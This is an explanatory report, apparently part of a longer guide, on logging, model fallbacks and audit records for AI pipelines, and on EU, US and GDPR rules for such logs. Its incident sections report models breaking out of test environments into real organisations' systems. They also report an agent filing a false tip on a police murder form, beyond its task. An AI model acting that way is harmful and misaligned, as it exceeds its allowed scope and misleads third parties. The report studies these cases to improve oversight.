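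- **Final failures and their treatment.** The number should be separate for each model and method, because one method may fail more often than another. The report should also name any model that the authors dropped.

A short table would cover most of this for the insurer's test of 1,000 letters. The breakdown is invented, but it adds up to the earlier totals.

| Source of the record | Letters | Correct |
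|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 800 | 736 |
| Informed retry | 110 | 93 |
| Fallback prompt | 50 | 35 |
| No valid record after three attempts | 40 | none |

The pipeline made 1,290 attempts, or 1.29 per letter. A reader can use these numbers to work out both the 90.0% and the 86.4%, and to see that only 70% of the fallback prompt's records are correct. If the insurer fills the 40 gaps with a default value, those records need their own row.

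## Fallbacks and logs observed in running services

The developers of the pipelines above chose when to switch models. Anthropic now also switches models for its customers, who have to find out from a label on the answer, a field in the response or a policy document.

### Health questions that went to another model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, at the time its most capable generally available model, on 9 June 2026. When a safety classifier flagged a question in Anthropic's apps, the next most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over. *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions During the Initial Claude Fable 5 Deployment* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happened with ordinary health questions. The researchers took 500 questions from HealthSearchQA, a public collection of 3,173 health queries. They typed each one into Anthropic's website once,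 in a new chat, during the four days before Anthropic suspended the model. An on-screen notice showed when the service had switched models.

The service sent 243 of the 500 questions (48.6%) to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 answered 236 in full. It also started to answer the other 21, but a safety interruption stopped it partway. The rate depended heavily on the subject:

| Subject | Sent to Opus 4.8 | Share | 95% confidence interval |
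|---|---|---|---|
| Oncology | 32 of 36 | 88.9% | 75% to 96% |
| Reproduction and obstetrics | 23 of 29 | 79.3% | 62% to 90% |
| Infectious disease | 34 of 50 | 68.0% | 54% to 79% |
| Other or general | 95 of 223 | 42.6% | 36% to 49% |
| Mental and behavioural health | 5 of 19 | 26.3% | 12% to 49% |

The small groups make the exact ranking uncertain, but the gap between oncology and mental health is too large to be chance.

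The service usually rerouted questions that contained certain words. It rerouted 27 of the 30 questions containing "cancer" and all ten containing "spread", but only 1 of the 55 about diagnosis or treatment. It also rerouted "Can low blood pressure cause blue lips?" but let Fable 5 answer the same question about high blood pressure. The researchers never rephrased a question and resubmitted it, so they can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the medical content. They also asked each question only once, so the two blue-lips questions might get different results if asked again.

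Adiniaev and colleagues had to enter everything by hand in a few days, so they took the first 500 questions in alphabetical order rather than a random sample. Health queries tend to start with a word like "can", "how" or "what", so this order partly determined which types of question were included. Questions about prognosis or severity made up 32% of the sample but 13.4% of the full collection. Reweighting the results to match the collection gave 48.8% by question type and 47.5% by subject, so the overall figure doesn't seem to depend much on the sampling. Reweighting can't fix everything, though, since the sample had only seven questions about symptoms or causes to represent 265.

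A more serious gap is that nobody recorded Opus 4.8's answers. It may have answered nearly all 243 questions well, or it may have declined some. The 48.6% therefore measures how often switching happened, not how many people got no answer or a worse one.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 95 of the same 500 questions. Only 25 of those were among the 243 that Anthropic had rerouted, compared with about 46 expected if the two systems' decisions were unrelated. The two safety systems flagged largely different questions, even though Iyengar found that models tend to make the same mistakes. A developer whose requests keep triggering one company's classifier might therefore benefit from a fallback model from another company, although this comparison didn't measure answer quality either.

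### Why the provider's figure was under 5%

Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That average covers all uses of the model, and most users are not asking about cancer. If 5% of all sessions each consisted of one health question like those in the study, and 48.6% of those sessions fell back, they would add only 2.4 percentage points to the overall rate. Both figures could therefore be accurate.

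The units also differ, since Anthropic counted sessions, which can contain many messages, and the researchers counted single questions. Counting by session probably raises Anthropic's figure. If each message had a 1% chance of triggering a switch, about 10% of ten-message sessions would include at least one. The large gap between the two rates must therefore come mainly from the subject matter.

The high fallback rate for health questions is partly deliberate. Fable 5's launch announcement said that the model would, for the time being, fall back on most requests related to biology and chemistry. Users who read that far would have expected a high rate for health questions, which the 5% average alone would not suggest. Similarly, an insurer choosing a model for medical claims could not rely on any provider's average and would need to run a sample of its own letters to learn its own rate.

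### A switch without a notice

The researchers could count switches because the website announced them, but it did not do so for one group of requests. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Fable 5 silently downgraded some requests about advanced AI development. Anthropic had disclosed the practice in the model's system card, a 319-page safety document. Readers of the card could learn that some requests went to a weaker model, but not which ones.

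After AI researchers complained, Anthropic announced the day after the release that it would make these switches visible and give API users a reason for each refusal. A spokesperson apologised and said the company had made "the wrong tradeoff".

For an audit, a general warning is much less useful than a notice on each answer. The insurer's attempt record has a field for the model that answered, which the insurer fills in from the provider's response. If the response doesn't show that the provider substituted another model, the insurer will unknowingly record the wrong one. It can't check the entry, because the test Karvonen and colleagues designed requires the model's weights.

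### The routing after June

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June and restored it on 1 July with an additional cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. It also says that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign, and that it made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

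In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that a retrained classifier cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Flagged biology requests, which still include virology, toxicology and molecular design, now go to Claude Opus 5. If the same reduction applied to the 500 health questions, about 7% would still switch models. That is a guess, because Anthropic measured the change across its own products and nobody has published a rerun of the study. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported a further change that could reduce cybersecurity interventions by roughly 60% per session for some users.

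The biology update reached Anthropic's own apps and platform first and was due to reach Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services later. So for a while, two companies could send the same request to the same model name on the same day and get answers from different models. The 48.6% figure covers four days in June, and an insurer can't use it, or any other published rate, to work out which model read a particular letter in August.

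### What a caller can find out

App users see a notice when the model changes, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* adds that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so an attachment can cause a switch even if the user's message is harmless. Anthropic now applies the same visible switching to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

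When a program that calls the model directly gets a refusal, it gets no substitute answer unless its developer has turned on fallback. In June, the developer had to name the fallback model in the request. A later version of the interface also accepts the setting "default", which lets Anthropic choose the model. Anthropic doesn't publish which model it will choose, so a developer who uses this setting can learn the model's name only from the response.

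The "model" field contains the model's name, "usage.iterations" lists the attempts, and a separate marker shows where and why one model took over from another. A log that copies all three records the switch well, but Anthropic's documentation describes several cases that a simple logger would record incorrectly.

In streaming, the program receives the answer piece by piece, and the opening message names the requested model. If a classifier interrupts that model halfway, the fallback model continues from the unfinished text. An insurer that requests Fable 5, with Opus as the fallback, could therefore receive a record with a date from Fable 5 and an amount from Opus. A logger that saves the model's name when the stream opens will record Fable 5 as the source of both.

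Without streaming, the service discards the unfinished text, and the fallback model starts the response from the beginning. The insurer can see how many tokens the first model produced, but it never receives the text and so can't log it.

Retries can also hide a fallback from a program that checks only for the takeover marker. For about an hour after a switch, the service sends further requests in that conversation straight to the model that took over. These requests carry no marker because no model has declined them. An informed retry continues the same conversation, so if attempt 1 on a claim letter fell back to Opus, attempt 2 would probably go to Opus as well. The program would then wrongly report that Fable 5 had answered attempt 2.

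Evaluators ran into a version of this problem in June. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded each switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 as a separate log event but did not mark it in the answer. To get Fable 5's own score, evaluators had to search the logs and remove the tasks that Opus 4.8 had answered. An evaluator who read only the answers would have published a score for a mixture of the two models.

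### Missing entries and unread transcripts

Until Microsoft fixed the problem in August 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software, could read files without leaving an entry in the audit log. A hash chain over the log would still have passed every check, because the gap did not require anyone to alter the log. A security officer searching the log for everyone who had opened a confidential file could have wrongly concluded that Copilot had never read it.

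Anthropic had the opposite problem with its own evaluations in 2026, because it had stored the evidence but not looked at it. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its stored transcripts for similar events. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review covered 141,006 runs and took one day to identify three incidents in which a model had entered the systems of real organisations. The earliest dated from April, so the evidence had been stored for about three months. The company acknowledged that it and its testing partner could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. The two affected organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

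The July review was also incomplete. It covered runs in which Anthropic thought a model could have reached the internet, and it relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of relevant transcripts. Anthropic came across them in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and found a fourth incident, from January. Reading the original search results more carefully would not have revealed this incident, because they did not include the transcripts that contained it.

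Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. It scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Anthropic already knew about all four cases when it began the scan described in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, but the article treats the scan as what it took to find them. Its broader argument is more convincing. A duty to report an incident begins only when a company knows about it, and finding out takes a lot of work. One person reading a transcript a minute would need about 77 working years to read the 9.2 million left after the first stage removed 98% of the material. Logs on this scale are useful only with software to search them, and any search can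 miss things, as the first search did.

Even a complete transcript can mislead its reader. In July, Anthropic drew conclusions about what its models had believed from their written reasoning, but after more analysis it decided that its claims were too strong to base on that text alone. The same caution applies to an extraction log. If the model had added to its third answer on the burst-pipe letter that the letter mentions only one sum, the log would show that the model wrote this, but not that this was why it returned $480.

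### A false tip to the police

On the night of 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, filled in a tip form on a Philadelphia police website about an unsolved murder. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone in the area who matched the description. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but did not mention submitting forms.

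Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was made, and told the police 9 days later, on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Faster notification would have helped a little, but most of the 81-day delay arose because nobody had found the entry. For comparison, Anthropic notified the organisations affected by the three earlier incidents within three days of identifying them.

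Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police also had a record of the tip. After Anthropic told them about it, they found it in the website's tip records, marked as spam. It had never reached an investigator. The spam label prevented harm, but it also made it less likely that a person would see the tip and ask who had sent it. Anyone who did read it would have had no obvious reason to suspect a language model, because it sounded like a hesitant witness. Comparing both sides' records would have revealed the source, but the police did not know the other record existed.

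### Four conditions for accountability

A log makes somebody accountable for an error only if the system records the event, the owner keeps the record, someone reads it, and the people affected find out. The cases above met these conditions to different degrees:

| Case | Recorded | Kept | Read | Affected people told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot reading a file without an audit entry | No | Nothing to keep | Nothing to read | Not from this log |
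| Incident from January 2026 | Yes | Yes | August | Yes, after the discovery |
| Three incidents found in July 2026 | Yes | Yes | 24 July | From 27 July |
| False police tip of 18 July 2026 | Yes, by both sides | Yes | 28 September | 7 October |
| Health question sent to Opus 4.8 | Yes, in the chat | Not reported | Not needed | At once |

The first four cases went wrong because the record was missing or nobody looked at it for weeks or months, so better hashing would not have helped.

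The longer a company takes to discover errors, the longer it has to keep its records. For Fable 5 and similar models, Anthropic keeps business customers' prompts and answers for 30 days and then deletes them in almost all cases. This is a reasonable compromise between catching misuse and protecting privacy. The limit doesn't apply to Anthropic's own evaluations. If it did, Anthropic would have deleted the transcript of the police tip on about 17 August, six weeks before anyone found it. A customer whose disputes take more than a month to surface can't rely on the provider's copy.

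Someone has to be responsible for reading the log. In July, Anthropic started its search because another company had published an incident, and in August it found the January case while preparing files for an outside reviewer. Neither was a routine check. The insurer could schedule one, such as a weekly search of its attempt records for conflicting amounts. A claims handler could read a few dozen of the resulting letters in an afternoon, but probably not thousands.

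The last row of the table shows that the people affected can learn of an event before anyone reads a log. The website automatically told its users about the switch as soon as it happened. The insurer could do the same by sending each claimant the extracted date, amount and cause, and asking for corrections. The claimant with the burst pipe knows that the floor cost $4,200 and would probably object to $480 within days. This wouldn't catch every error, because claimants have less reason to complain when the recorded amount is too high, and some people don't read letters from insurers. But thousands of people with a direct interest in the result could check the records, and it would cost the insurer little more than postage.

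### Incidents that nobody has found

Each of these incidents was found because somebody eventually looked. Undiscovered incidents are missing from the evidence, and the reported ones can't be used to count them.

This affects the delays as well as the number of cases. The tip took 72 days to discover and the January incident took about seven months. Any incident from the same period that is still undiscovered has already gone on longer but isn't counted in any average, so published delays are probably too short.

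Readers can't use the reports to rank companies either. Anthropic appears repeatedly here partly because it searched its transcripts and published the results. A company that never searches has no incidents to report, so it would look safer in a simple count.

It is also hard to say how often the affected organisations notice a problem first. The police and two of the organisations in the July report did not. An organisation that noticed and blocked strange activity without learning its source would not have produced a public report, so these cases may make noticing seem rarer than it is.

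The scan of 481 million transcripts is better evidence because it covers a known number of records, including those with no incident. But it covers only one company and one kind of event. The scan also found the four known incidents again, which is a useful but weak check on the method. A scan that detected only half of such incidents would still have about a 6% chance of detecting all four. These four may also have been easier to find than most, since earlier searches had found them.

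The insurer could estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by planting some. Suppose it adds 50 test letters to the log, each with a wrong amount, and the weekly review catches 40 of them. If the review also finds 80 real errors, the true number of real errors is probably nearer 100, because the review missed a fifth of the planted ones. This estimate will be too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones, so the test letters should include some like the burst-pipe letter, where the wrong amount is a real figure from the text.

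## What laws, standards and supervisors ask for

The insurer could probably have deleted both rejected attempts on the burst-pipe letter without breaking any law on AI logging. The main laws and draft standards require companies to record relevant events, but largely let them decide which events are relevant. European data protection law limits what the insurer may keep, because the letter and the answers contain information about an identifiable claimant.

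### Which pipelines the EU AI Act covers

The EU's 2024 AI Act requires logging only for high-risk systems. Some of these are parts of products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery. The rest are used for purposes listed in Annex III, including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The only insurance uses on the list are risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. Household insurance claims aren't listed, so the logging articles don't apply to the burst-pipe letter.

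If the insurer also used the pipeline to extract applicants' illnesses from health insurance applications and calculate premiums from them, that system would most likely be high-risk. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, which might describe the extraction on its own. But the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, and estimating someone's future health costs from their medical history is profiling.

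### What Article 12 requires

The main rule, set out in the European Commission's *Article 12*, is that a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after launch, or to monitoring by the deployer (the organisation that uses the system).

The article doesn't mention retries, fallbacks, failed attempts, hashes or tamper evidence. The Act's cybersecurity article covers attacks by unauthorised third parties, so it doesn't address an insurer that rewrites its own log.

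Article 12 includes one list of minimum log contents, including the start and end of each use, the reference database and the people who verified the results. The list applies only to remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's unfinished compliance notes, mistakenly presents a version of it as the minimum for every high-risk system. A health insurer that copied that version would have a field for a reference database it doesn't have and would still not record the prompt version.

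There is a fairly strong case that a rejection in the health-insurance pipeline is a relevant event, because the provider should know if the share of applications that reach the fallback prompt doubles. But a counter would show this without storing any rejected answers.

The Act covers changes of prompt or model more clearly. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* includes the Act's definition of a substantial modification, which is a change after launch that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a developer later adds a fallback prompt that asks for a single illness per applicant, and it makes the system much less accurate, the change could meet that definition. The insurer could find out only if its log showed which prompt was used for each application.

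*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors are not enough for compliance when people and AI work together on high-risk tasks, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, which system logs do not capture. This is sound advice, since the claimant's $480 came partly from a person's decision to approve the fallback prompt. However, the paper's claim about compliance goes further than the Act, which requires the names of human reviewers only for biometric systems.

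### Six months, with exceptions

activeMind.legal's *Article 19* reproduces the rule on storage for providers, the companies that develop a system or put it into service under their own name. They must keep the automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. An insurer that builds a pipeline and uses it under its own name is both.

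Both articles cover only logs under the company's control. The insurer doesn't control the model provider's servers, so it would not break the rule if Anthropic deleted its copy of the prompts after 30 days.

Under a special rule, financial institutions must keep the logs as part of the documentation required by EU financial services law if that law regulates their internal governance, as it does for insurers. The health insurer should therefore check the retention period in its financial rules before it sets the logs to be deleted after six months.

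Together, these two duties might lead a cautious lawyer to recommend logging less. Article 12 concerns what a system can record, and Article 19 concerns the logs it has generated. If the health-insurance pipeline automatically logs every rejected answer, the insurer probably has to keep those entries for six months. If the pipeline never logs them, the insurer only has to defend its view that they weren't relevant.

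Keeping logs for six months would have been enough for the claimant who called in the third month, but not for the January incident that Anthropic found in its own transcripts about seven months later.

### The new dates

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, including Article 12, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. Many proposals for AI audit logs still give the old date for Article 12.

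According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, Article 12 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The health insurer therefore has about a year left to comply, and a manufacturer with the same pipeline inside a medical device has about 20 months.

The old date, 2 August 2026, is easy to mistake for a current one because it is still the Act's general date of application. The National Law Review warns companies not to treat the amendment as a broad pause.

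One reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, explains that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

### Two unfinished logging standards

European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Following one is voluntary, but once the EU's Official Journal has published its reference, the law presumes that a conforming system meets the requirements the standard covers. Without such a standard, the health insurer has to work out for itself which events are "relevant".

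Two draft standards deal with logging. The international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, covers the technical side, and the European draft, prEN 18229-1, connects logging to the Act. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, describes this division as deliberate because it avoids parallel work at both levels. The European draft incorporates at least part of the international one by reference, so meeting a requirement in ISO/IEC 24970 can become part of complying with the Act.

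Smith reported in early June that ISO/IEC 24970 had just become a final draft, normally the last stage before publication, and that prEN 18229-1 had reached the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment. In July, *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), the official list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, still listed both as under development. According to the European Parliament, only one harmonised standard for the Act had appeared by late October, and it covers quality management. The European editions have target dates of 30 May 2027 (prEN 18229-1) and 14 June 2027 (ISO/IEC 24970). If these dates hold, companies will have about six months to adapt before December 2027.

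### What the drafts contain

In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" only a possibility. The table applies these distinctions to CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, the 2025 draft that preceded the final draft.

| Subject | Wording | Effect on the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Links between related events | "Shall", if needed to manage risk, relevant to the purpose and technically feasible | Probably needs a parent-attempt field in a high-risk system |
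| Order of entries | "Should" match the order of events | Recommended |
| Integrity and confidentiality | The organisation "shall" identify its requirements | Must consider the question, but sets its own level |
| Checks for tampering | Logging "can" include them | Optional |
| Full or broken log | The documentation "shall", as applicable, specify how the system handles failure | Must write down whether the pipeline stops or continues |

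A hash chain would therefore be one way for the insurer to meet a requirement it had set for itself. If the insurer decided that ordinary access controls were enough, these provisions would not oblige it to add an outside anchor.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, lists "retry attempts" and "fallback mechanisms" among the information that logs must capture under clause 8 of the draft, along with the failed operation, any escalation and the steps to recovery. That would cover most of what happened to the burst-pipe letter. But the draft's table of contents divides clause 8 into required and recommended information, while VDE's summary puts everything under "must", so logging retries may only be recommended.

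The draft defines an error as a discrepancy between an observed value and the "true, specified or theoretically correct" one, which covers the markdown fence and the missing amount. It also covers the accepted $480, although a program can't log an error it hasn't detected.

CEN's *prEN 18229-1* defines traceability under Article 12 more narrowly, as the ability to reconstruct enough of how a system was functioning for an authority or the provider to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A record showing that version 3 of an approved fallback prompt was running in March might be enough for that. The definition doesn't mention claimants or individual outputs, so a record that satisfies it may not show why one letter produced $480, which is what the claimant wants to know.

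Its definition of harm covers injury to health and interference with fundamental rights. Damage to property counts only when it can lead to one of these. Interference can be economic, so a wrongly priced health insurance policy might qualify, but a $4,200 underpayment on a kitchen floor probably wouldn't.

If a possible harm is irreversible, the draft improves on the six-month minimum by requiring the company to keep the logs until the harm can be identified and attributed. An underpayment is reversible because the insurer can still pay the missing $4,200, so this rule wouldn't extend the storage period for the burst-pipe letter.

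Both drafts allow for changes to what is logged. The introduction to ISO/IEC 24970 states that developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running, and prEN 18229-1 has a section on continual reassessment of the events to log. For example, an insurer that had discarded rejected answers as routine format errors would have good reason to start keeping them after its first dispute over an amount.

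### A suggestion and a rule in US finance

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees US brokerage firms. In the *GenAI* section of its 2026 annual oversight report, released in December 2025, FINRA says that monitoring "may include storing prompt and output logs", recording when the firm used each version of a model, and having people review outputs. It introduces the whole list as things firms "may want to consider". The section doesn't mention retries, fallbacks or tamper evidence.

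Summaries can make FINRA's guidance sound firmer than it is. Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a law firm's client update, refers to FINRA's "expanded expectations" for testing and monitoring. The guidance itself creates no new duty to keep prompts, but it reminds firms that FINRA's existing supervision and recordkeeping rules apply to AI as they do to any other tool.

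Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is binding. It lists the records that brokers must preserve and for how long. They must keep business communications for at least three years. For decades, brokers had to keep electronic records in write-once storage, which nobody can overwrite or erase during the retention period. Since a 2022 amendment, they may instead use a system with a complete, time-stamped audit trail. The trail must show every change and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it, and it must allow the broker to recreate the original record.

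A hash chain alone would not satisfy this requirement, because a hash can't restore an earlier figure. The broker would also need a copy of each version. The rule does not require hashes or an outside anchor, so an audit trail that satisfies it may still depend on trusting the broker or its storage company.

The SEC's "audit trail" also covers a different period from the insurer's attempt log, because it starts only once a required record exists. Suppose a broker uses a similar pipeline to extract the amount from clients' letters requesting transfers. This is realistic, since FINRA reports that summarising and extracting information is the most common use of generative AI among its members. The broker must keep the client's letter because it is a business communication. If the extracted amount becomes part of a required record, the trail must show any later correction. The two rejected answers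 came before that record existed, so they are not earlier versions of it. The broker would have to keep them under this rule only if they were required records in their own right, and it is doubtful that an answer read only by a validator is a business communication.

A broker that follows FINRA's suggestion could therefore keep more evidence about the attempts than one that follows only the SEC's rule. But the suggestion refers to "prompt and output logs", and a firm could reasonably take "output" to mean only the final output.

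### Permanent logs and the right to erasure

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the burst-pipe letter even though the AI Act's logging articles do not. The GDPR limits personal data to what the purpose requires and forbids keeping it in identifiable form for longer than necessary. It also gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances. A permanent log that nobody can change conflicts with all of these rules if it contains claim letters.

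Despite the right to erasure, a company may keep data that it needs to meet a legal obligation or to establish, exercise or defend a legal claim. The insurer can justify keeping all three attempts while the claimant disputes the $480. It would have more trouble justifying permanently storing 10,000 letters a day because a few of them might lead to a dispute.

The AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months unless data protection law provides otherwise, and the GDPR makes an exception for legal obligations, which include the duty to keep logs. Keeping necessary entries for six months should therefore be defensible under both laws, but including full medical histories in every entry might not be if a reference to the application would be enough.

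The GDPR can also help the claimant, because it gives people a right to a copy of their personal data. A rejected answer that contains the cost of someone's floor is arguably part of that data. The claimant may therefore be able to obtain the $4,680 figure by asking for it, but only if the insurer still has attempt 1.

Replacing text with hashes doesn't automatically take a log outside the GDPR. As long as the insurer has the letter, it can hash the text again and find the matching entry, so the hash still relates to a person it can identify. An outsider might also find the match by guessing the amount. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that pseudonymised data are not personal data for everyone in all cases, and that it matters whether the recipient can identify the person. The single anchored hash that the outside auditor holds for a whole day of mail is therefore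 probably not personal data in the auditor's hands.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, published draft guidelines on blockchains for consultation in April 2025. The Board recommends keeping personal data off the chain where possible and advises against storing it there as readable text. It also says that companies can't use technical impossibility as an excuse for not erasing data, because they should have considered erasure before choosing the technology. A hash chain on the insurer's own disk raises the same erasure problem, although it isn't a blockchain. If the insurer anchored its hashes on a public blockchain, the guidelines would apply directly.

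### Deletion by destroying a key

The insurer can reconcile most of these demands by keeping the text encrypted outside the chain, as Agent Flight Recorder does. For each attempt, the program would:

1. generate a secret key and a long random value;
2. encrypt the letter, the raw answer and the random value with the key, and store the result in a separate database;
3. hash the random value together with the text, and put only this hash in the chain;
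4. destroy the key and the encrypted text when the storage period ends.

The insurer could delete the encrypted text from its own disk, but backups may hold dozens of copies that are hard to find and edit. Destroying the key makes those copies unreadable. The random value is lost with them, so nobody can test guesses against the hash that remains in the chain.

The method works only if the key cannot be recovered. If the nightly backup includes the keys, or if the program can derive each one from a master key, the insurer can still read the text. Deleting the key also does not affect copies in a debugging log or the claims database. Because encryption may weaken over the decades, the insurer should also delete the encrypted text wherever it can reach it.

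After the insurer destroys the keys for the burst-pipe letter, an auditor can still check some things:

| Evidence | After the keys are gone |
|---|---|
| Hash chain and anchors | Still pass verification |
| Times, prompt versions, models and validator verdicts | Still readable |
| Number of letters that used fallback version 3 | Can still be counted |
| Amount in attempt 1 | Lost |
| Match between a raw answer and its hash | Can no longer be checked |

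The second row can still contain personal data. A task number such as "letter 20417" identifies the claimant if the claims database links it to a name, and an error message may quote part of the letter. The insurer should encrypt the full error message with the rest of the text and leave only an error code unencrypted. It also has to delete the link between the task number and the name eventually.

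The program can preserve some evidence from the text by extracting it before destroying the keys. For example, it could compare the amounts across all attempts and store only whether they differ. A year later, an auditor could still learn that 3% of the letters handled by the fallback prompt had conflicting amounts, but not what the amounts were.

Erasure also gives a dishonest insurer an excuse for destroying evidence. An employee who wants to hide the $4,680 can destroy the key to attempt 1 and call it routine data protection, and the chain will still pass verification. The insurer should therefore log each erasure as a separate event, with the date, reason and approver, and block erasure while a complaint is open. If the key to attempt 1 is gone but the keys to attempts 2 and 3 still exist, a storage limit is unlikely to be the reason.
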